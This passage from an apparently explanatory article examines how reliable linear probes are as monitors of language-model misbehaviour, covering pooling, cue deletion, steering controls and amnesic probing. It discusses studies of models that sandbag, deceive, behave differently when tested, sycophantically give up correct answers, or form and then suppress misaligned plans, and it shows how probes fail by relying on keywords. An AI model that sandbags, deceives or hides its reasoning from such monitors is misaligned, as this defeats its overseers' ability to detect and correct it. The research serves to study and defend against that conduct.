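The labels are also noisy. If the model has a 20% chance of succeeding from some step, all eight attempts will fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the step will look hopeless. Requiring the rate to stay low at later steps reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more than the misaligned positions. They cite the averaged probes, which seem to have picked up some information that did not improve the scores of single probes.

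### Averaging over different tokens

Pooling can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. A LessWrong post described earlier found that probes trained on role-played deception scored honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. In a follow-up, its author investigated whether averaging over the whole response contributed to this result. The role-played responses were free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses were structured answers to multiple-choice questions, so their averages could differ for many reasons besides deception.

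The author trained two probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations for role-played responses, one using averages over the whole response and the other using averages over the last four tokens. Each probe then scored 912 honest and deceptive responses from the sandbagging dataset, once in their original form and once with each response replaced by a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

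| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement raised the probe's score with one pooling method and lowered it with the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Someone who tried only one method could have concluded that a uniform format helps the probe or that it hurts, depending on the method they chose.

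The increase to 0.428 brings the probe closer to chance. The probe had ranked the classes in the wrong order and now separates them less, so the increase is not an improvement in detecting deception. The fixed sentence also removed any reasoning that might have revealed sandbagging, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of content. In earlier tests on other models, removing only the formatting tags had not meaningfully changed the whole-response score.

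The source of the questions was also a confound. Nearly all the deceptive responses answered questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones answered questions from MMLU. A score based only on which dataset a question came from had an AUROC of 0.946, far higher than any probe's. A probe that detected the difference between the datasets but had its direction reversed would score far below 0.5, as the whole-response probe did. The same pattern of changes appeared within each dataset, but there were only 21 deceptive MMLU responses and 29 honest WMDP ones, too few to rule out the source as an explanation.

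The author lists other limits. The experiment used one fixed sentence, which always put the answer near the end, and its main test covered a single model, from the same family as the one used to choose the four-token window. In an early test on a Gemma model, the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-response score. The interval also leaves out variation from retraining the probes. The author found that the code had formatted some training responses incorrectly, but got a similar difference of 0.395 after correcting them.

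Pooling also affects comparisons with a baseline. Jeong and colleagues averaged over each passage for the probe scores above. They also tried a simpler probe, once with the average and once with the passage's middle token. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.914 with the average and 0.862 with the middle token, while the text-only baseline scored 0.854. The choice of pooling therefore largely determines whether the activations seem to add much beyond the text. The middle-token comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because the baseline receives the whole passage, while the middle token's activation can reflect only the text up to that point.

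A difference between pooling methods is sometimes a numerical error. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe on averaged activations at first performed near chance. The probe compared two class scores that were in the thousands but differed by only about 1, and the researchers had stored them in a number format that can represent only every eighth or sixteenth whole number at that size. For example, scores of 2,003 and 2,001 would both become 2,000. The researchers corrected the results by using a more precise format.

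### Different information at different tokens

A difference in probe accuracy between token positions can also reflect how the model works. In *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which studied models that reason in vectors instead of words, probes for misaligned reasoning were 89.7% accurate at the first of six reasoning vectors and 74.0% at the last. The number of misaligned cases the probes missed rose from 113 to 437 out of 1,000, while false alarms did not increase. The paper interprets this as the model forming a plan early and then suppressing it.

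Position mattered much less in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu inserted an error into a model's reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow it. The probes used activations from before, at and after the error, and changing which of these they received moved accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. A better method of labeling the outcomes lowered accuracy much more, from 99.9% to 75.0%, because the old labels had depended partly on the type of error inserted.

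Trying many positions and reporting the best one inflates the score, as choosing the best layer does. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark the prompts it classified as tests, then compared ten probes at several positions. The best result was a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets, just before the model began to reason. The same probe scored 0.609 at the start of the reasoning, where a different probe was strongest. Further into the reasoning, scores were near chance on two of the datasets. A researcher can avoid this inflation by using separate data to choose the position.

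*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) makes the clearest case for treating position as informative. In prompts to chat models, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat template adds to every instruction. They found that the instruction's last token encodes mainly whether the request is harmful, and the prompt's last token mainly whether the model will refuse it. In a LessWrong post about the paper, they say they chose these tokens because removing the markers after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

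A probe for harmful requests that reads the last token of the prompt, as many do, may be predicting refusal instead. It could still score well, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests in a typical dataset. To find out which one the probe predicts, a researcher needs requests for which the two differ, such as harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

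## What is learned by deleting the cue or intervening on the model?

Deleting a suspected cue from the text shows whether the probe depends on that cue. Changing the model's activations and measuring its behaviour shows whether the model uses what the probe found. If a probe meant to detect test awareness detects only multiple-choice layout, it would fail once a researcher removed the layout, but altering the activations along the probe's direction might still change the model's answers, because models use layout.

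### Deleting the evidence from the text

Datasets of misbehaviour often contain text that reveals the label. For example, a researcher may elicit sandbagging with a system prompt that tells the model to underperform, and the model may then discuss that instruction in its reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2026) tests probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out textual evidence, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 0.10 to 0.30.

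Boxo and colleagues also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. The comparison changes the model as well as the text, so the missing text may not account for the whole difference.

Filtering can mean deleting text before the model reads it, or only hiding the activations at those tokens from the probe. Hiding them is a weaker test, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) presented each of 306 true facts twice, once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. The probes read only the response, which was the fact without its last five words, because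 the system prompt contained the label. But the response was the same in both cases, so any difference in its activations must have come from the system prompt. That difference could reflect an intention to deceive or just a trace of the word "deceptive".

### An AUROC near 0.1 is a reversed ranking

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) describes probes for malicious requests as "sophisticated keyword counters". When the researchers removed highly predictive words from the prompts, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

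A probe that only counts keywords should have an AUROC of about 0.5 once the keywords are removed. With 100 prompts in each class, random scores would give an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an AUROC of 0.10 would be about ten standard deviations below chance. The probe still separated the classes very well, but it ranked the malicious prompts below the benign ones.

The drop is good evidence that the original ranking depended on the deleted words, but it isn't evidence that the activations contained no other signal. The deletion may also have created a new signal. If malicious prompts lose more words than benign ones, they become more fragmentary, and the probe may respond to that.

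Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and benign prompts average 0. Each malicious prompt contains three hazard words that add 2 points each, so malicious prompts average 6. Suppose also that the gap left by deleting any word lowers the score by 0.6.

| Words deleted | Malicious average | Benign average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three hazard words from each malicious prompt | −1.8 | 0 | 0.10 |
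| Three unrelated words from each malicious prompt | 4.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three hazard words from each malicious prompt, three unrelated words from each benign one | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0.50 |

This imaginary probe really is a keyword counter, and the gaps alone push its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.10. The obvious control is to delete the same amount of unrelated text from the same prompts. Here the control lowers the average score by 1.8 but leaves the AUROC at 1.00, so the AUROC alone could wrongly suggest that gaps don't matter. Researchers should compare the scores as well as the AUROCs. Deleting equal amounts from both classes removes the problem in this example.

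Reversing the probe's scores wouldn't necessarily give a usable detector either. *Testing the Test* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, argues that AUROCs below 0.5 can come from the way two classes overlap, in which case the ranking may be unstable.

Matched controls can be hard to build. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent's preference for a wrong action depended on a keyword in its instructions. The researchers replaced the keyword in one condition and an equally frequent, unrelated word in the control condition. They found a suitable control word in only 128 of 165 cases, so the two conditions don't cover quite the same cases.

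### Retraining, selecting and matching

Testing the original probe on prompts with the cue deleted shows whether it depends on the cue, while training a new probe on those prompts shows whether anything else predicts the label. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues for retraining because, without it, a drop in accuracy may come from artefacts of the editing rather than lost information. The paper's method, remove and retrain, deletes the features that seem most important, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as deleting the same share of features at random.

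Retraining the probe only partly solves the problem, because the language model still processes text with parts deleted. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends also training the model on such text, but that changes the model the researcher wanted to study.

Researchers can avoid editing prompts by selecting ones that never contained the cue. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) paired benign and harmful requests about the same photographs, then kept the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard words. Probes on two models still had AUROCs of about 0.97 when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. The probes could therefore separate these requests without hazard words. The paper attributes the result to differences in sentence structure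 and in what the requests referred to, so the probes may have relied on other textual cues instead.

A stricter test uses pairs of benign and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that standard probes showed further weaknesses on such pairs, and that training on pairs substantially improved the probes in a small pilot study. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Wang and colleagues' probes had made this mistake even more often.

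Other probes seem to need no keywords. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a probe for a speaker's intent scored at least 0.98 in the later layers on phrasings it had not trained on, while a word-count classifier scored 0.48. The probe read a token from an ending that was identical for both intents. But only one intent came with an explicit instruction, such as "be blunt", so the probe could be detecting the presence of an instruction instead of the intent, a possibility noted in the paper.

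### When words are legitimate evidence

When a probe is used as a monitor, words that express the behaviour may be what it should detect. For example, a request for help with a chemical weapon usually mentions the weapon. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested linear probes as detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. This result holds whether or not the model represents harmful intent. Reliance on keywords is a practical problem for a monitor if it causes false alarms or lets reworded requests through.

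The same words are a confound when the claim is about more than the text, for example that a probe detects deception the model never expresses. For that claim, an AUROC of 0.89 on transcripts that mention sandbagging is weak evidence, and the 0.51 that Boxo and colleagues found without such mentions is more relevant.

A probe can also be useful for what it adds to a monitor that reads the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Parrack and colleagues measure this by giving the same monitor the transcript with and without the probe's scores. It also notes that access to a model's internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the answer is already clear from the transcript. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from direct comparisons with text monitors. Probes did at least as well on several tasks, including detecting some strategic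 lies, but access to internals did not improve an agent that audits models.

### Steering and its controls

Tests of whether the model uses a direction also need controls. In steering experiments, adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb the model, so researchers compare the vector along the probe's direction with random vectors of the same length, as Sahoo and colleagues did.

Random directions can also have systematic effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from story content labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the rate of this content by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The probe's direction had a far larger effect, raising the rate by 23.7 points compared with the random direction, while its reverse lowered it by 17.8. The paper acknowledges that one random direction is a limited control.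 *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that steering in random directions made some larger Qwen models drift towards English, and recommends judging a direction's effect against the model's general sensitivity.

Vectors of equal length may also disturb a model unequally. A random vector probably lies mostly along directions to which the model barely responds, whereas a difference between real activations lies where activations actually vary. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added two stricter controls:

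- Directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels.
- Directions matched by how much they change the model's output probabilities on unrelated material.

Across four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, the real directions substantially outperformed all the controls, but they also affected more than the behaviour they targeted. Raj chose steering strengths that should lower accuracy on three general benchmarks by at most one percentage point. On new data, only 37.5% of these interventions both had the intended effect and stayed within that limit. The effects also transferred unevenly from multiple-choice answers to free-form text.

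A failed steering experiment doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept, because the probe may have learned a poor direction for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on the model's output. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. The unrestricted probes evidently put weight on features that predicted the label but had little effect on the output.

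### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a vector, a researcher can remove a direction and test the model's behaviour. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · u)u

so nothing in the new activation varies along u. If the model relied on that variation, its behaviour should change.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested this on 25 prompts that Minerva-7B answered falsely. Removing the direction for the false answer's token corrected 11 of the answers. Removing a random direction changed seven outputs but corrected none, and removing the direction for an unrelated token also corrected none.

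Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied cases where a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which they called flips. They took the difference of means between flips and cases where the model kept its answer, using only questions that had produced both outcomes, then removed that direction at every layer. The table shows the results on other questions.

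| Model | Probe's AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three probes scored above their shuffled-label threshold, but removing each probe's direction had a clear effect only in Qwen2.5-7B. Passing a shuffled-label test therefore doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

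Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's accuracy predicts whether removing its direction will have an effect. Three models are little evidence for this, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the smaller model may show the same effect. As a negative control, they removed the weak direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this doesn't show the effect of removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B.

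### Removing the wrong thing

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 as a general test based on removal. The researcher deletes a property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its main task. The original version used null-space projection, which deletes one probe direction after another.

Kumar and colleagues object that this removes the wrong thing if the probe's direction includes correlated features. The example of evaluation and deployment prompts shows how. Suppose test status adds a vector u to the activation and multiple-choice layout adds v, both of length 1 and at right angles. Since 90% of evaluations and 10% of deployment prompts are multiple-choice, the difference of means is u + 0.8v. Removing that direction has these effects:

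u becomes 0.39u − 0.49v

v becomes 0.61v − 0.49u

Both features remain, and each now contains some of the other. The two classes have the same average activation, so a new difference-of-means probe would find nothing and the removal would look successful. But the activations for a free-form evaluation prompt now contain a negative amount of "multiple choice". If the model's behaviour changes, either feature could be the cause.

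Kumar and colleagues showed that this mixing can make a classifier depend on the concept the researcher meant to remove. They started with a classifier that detected number words and ignored the length of the text. They then applied null-space projection to remove length, using a dataset where the number-word and length labels agreed for 80% of examples. After seven steps, when accuracy had begun to fall, changing a text's length changed the classifier's output probability by about 0.25, more than it had at the start. A researcher using amnesic probing would interpret the fall in accuracy as a sign that the classifier had been using length all along.

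### More precise interventions

Newer methods remove less information besides the target concept. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares both with null-space projection by removing grammatical information from BERT. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

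| Method | Grammatical relations removed | As many random directions removed | Detailed parts of speech removed | As many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | 8.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Null-space projection severely damaged the model, but so did deleting the same number of random directions, so the damage can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. The method used 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, while mean projection needed 41. With mean projection and LEACE, removing grammatical information did much more damage than removing random directions.

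The researchers then gave the model the correct grammatical labels. Accuracy after mean projection or LEACE rose to about 97%, which supports the view that the missing grammar had caused the loss. This was higher than the original 94.1%, so the labels evidently supplied more than the model had lost.

Neither method solves the problem of correlated features. In the example, layout predicts test status with 90% accuracy, so LEACE has to alter the representation of layout to stop a linear classifier from predicting test status. Random directions don't control for this, because they are unlikely to align with the representation of layout.

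In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier criticism had tested only linear methods of removing a property. They compared these linear methods with counterfactual methods, which change a property to another value instead of deleting it. They altered BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then measured how fully that representation changed (completeness, C) and how little the representation of another noun's number changed (selectivity, S, which is not the selectivity Hewitt and Liang define). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). The table shows three of the six methods at the final layer.

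| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Null-space projection | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as null-space projection but moves each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. With most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, as we would expect if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. No method was reliable at every layer, and non-linear methods did better in layers 1 to 9.

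The comparison may be somewhat unfair to removal. Completeness was measured with separate probes, whose training data included no activations without grammatical number, because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with the idea of removal itself. They trained these probes on data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent, so that a probe for one noun's number wouldn't rely on the other's.

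### A causal effect doesn't identify the concept

Suppose the model has no concept of a test, and the researcher's "evaluation awareness" direction encodes only the prompt's layout. Adding or removing the direction may well change the model's answers, for instance whether it replies with a single letter. The direction could also have a larger effect than every random control, because the model uses layout. The experiment would then have established a causal effect of layout but mislabeled it as an effect of evaluation awareness.

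The capitulation study has a similar ambiguity. For any one question, the flips and holds came from different kinds of objection, such as plain doubt or disappointment. Among questions where only one of these two made Qwen2.5-7B flip, plain doubt did so in 49 cases and disappointment in 15. The direction may therefore reflect the wording of the objection as well as the tendency to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil found that 57% of this model's first-layer attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) beat their shuffled-label threshold. Heads this early can hardly represent whether the model is about to give in, and the researchers attribute part of the separation to the wording of the prompts. Removing the direction could have reduced flips by making the model less sensitive to that wording.

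Noël notes that researchers use the same difference of means to build directions for refusal, truthfulness and steering, so this ambiguity isn't limited to evaluation awareness. A crossed design reduces it because layout cancels out of the direction. The researcher can also measure the effect within one layout. If a model behaves differently on free-form evaluation and deployment prompts, and removing the direction shrinks that difference, multiple-choice layout is unlikely to explain the reduction.
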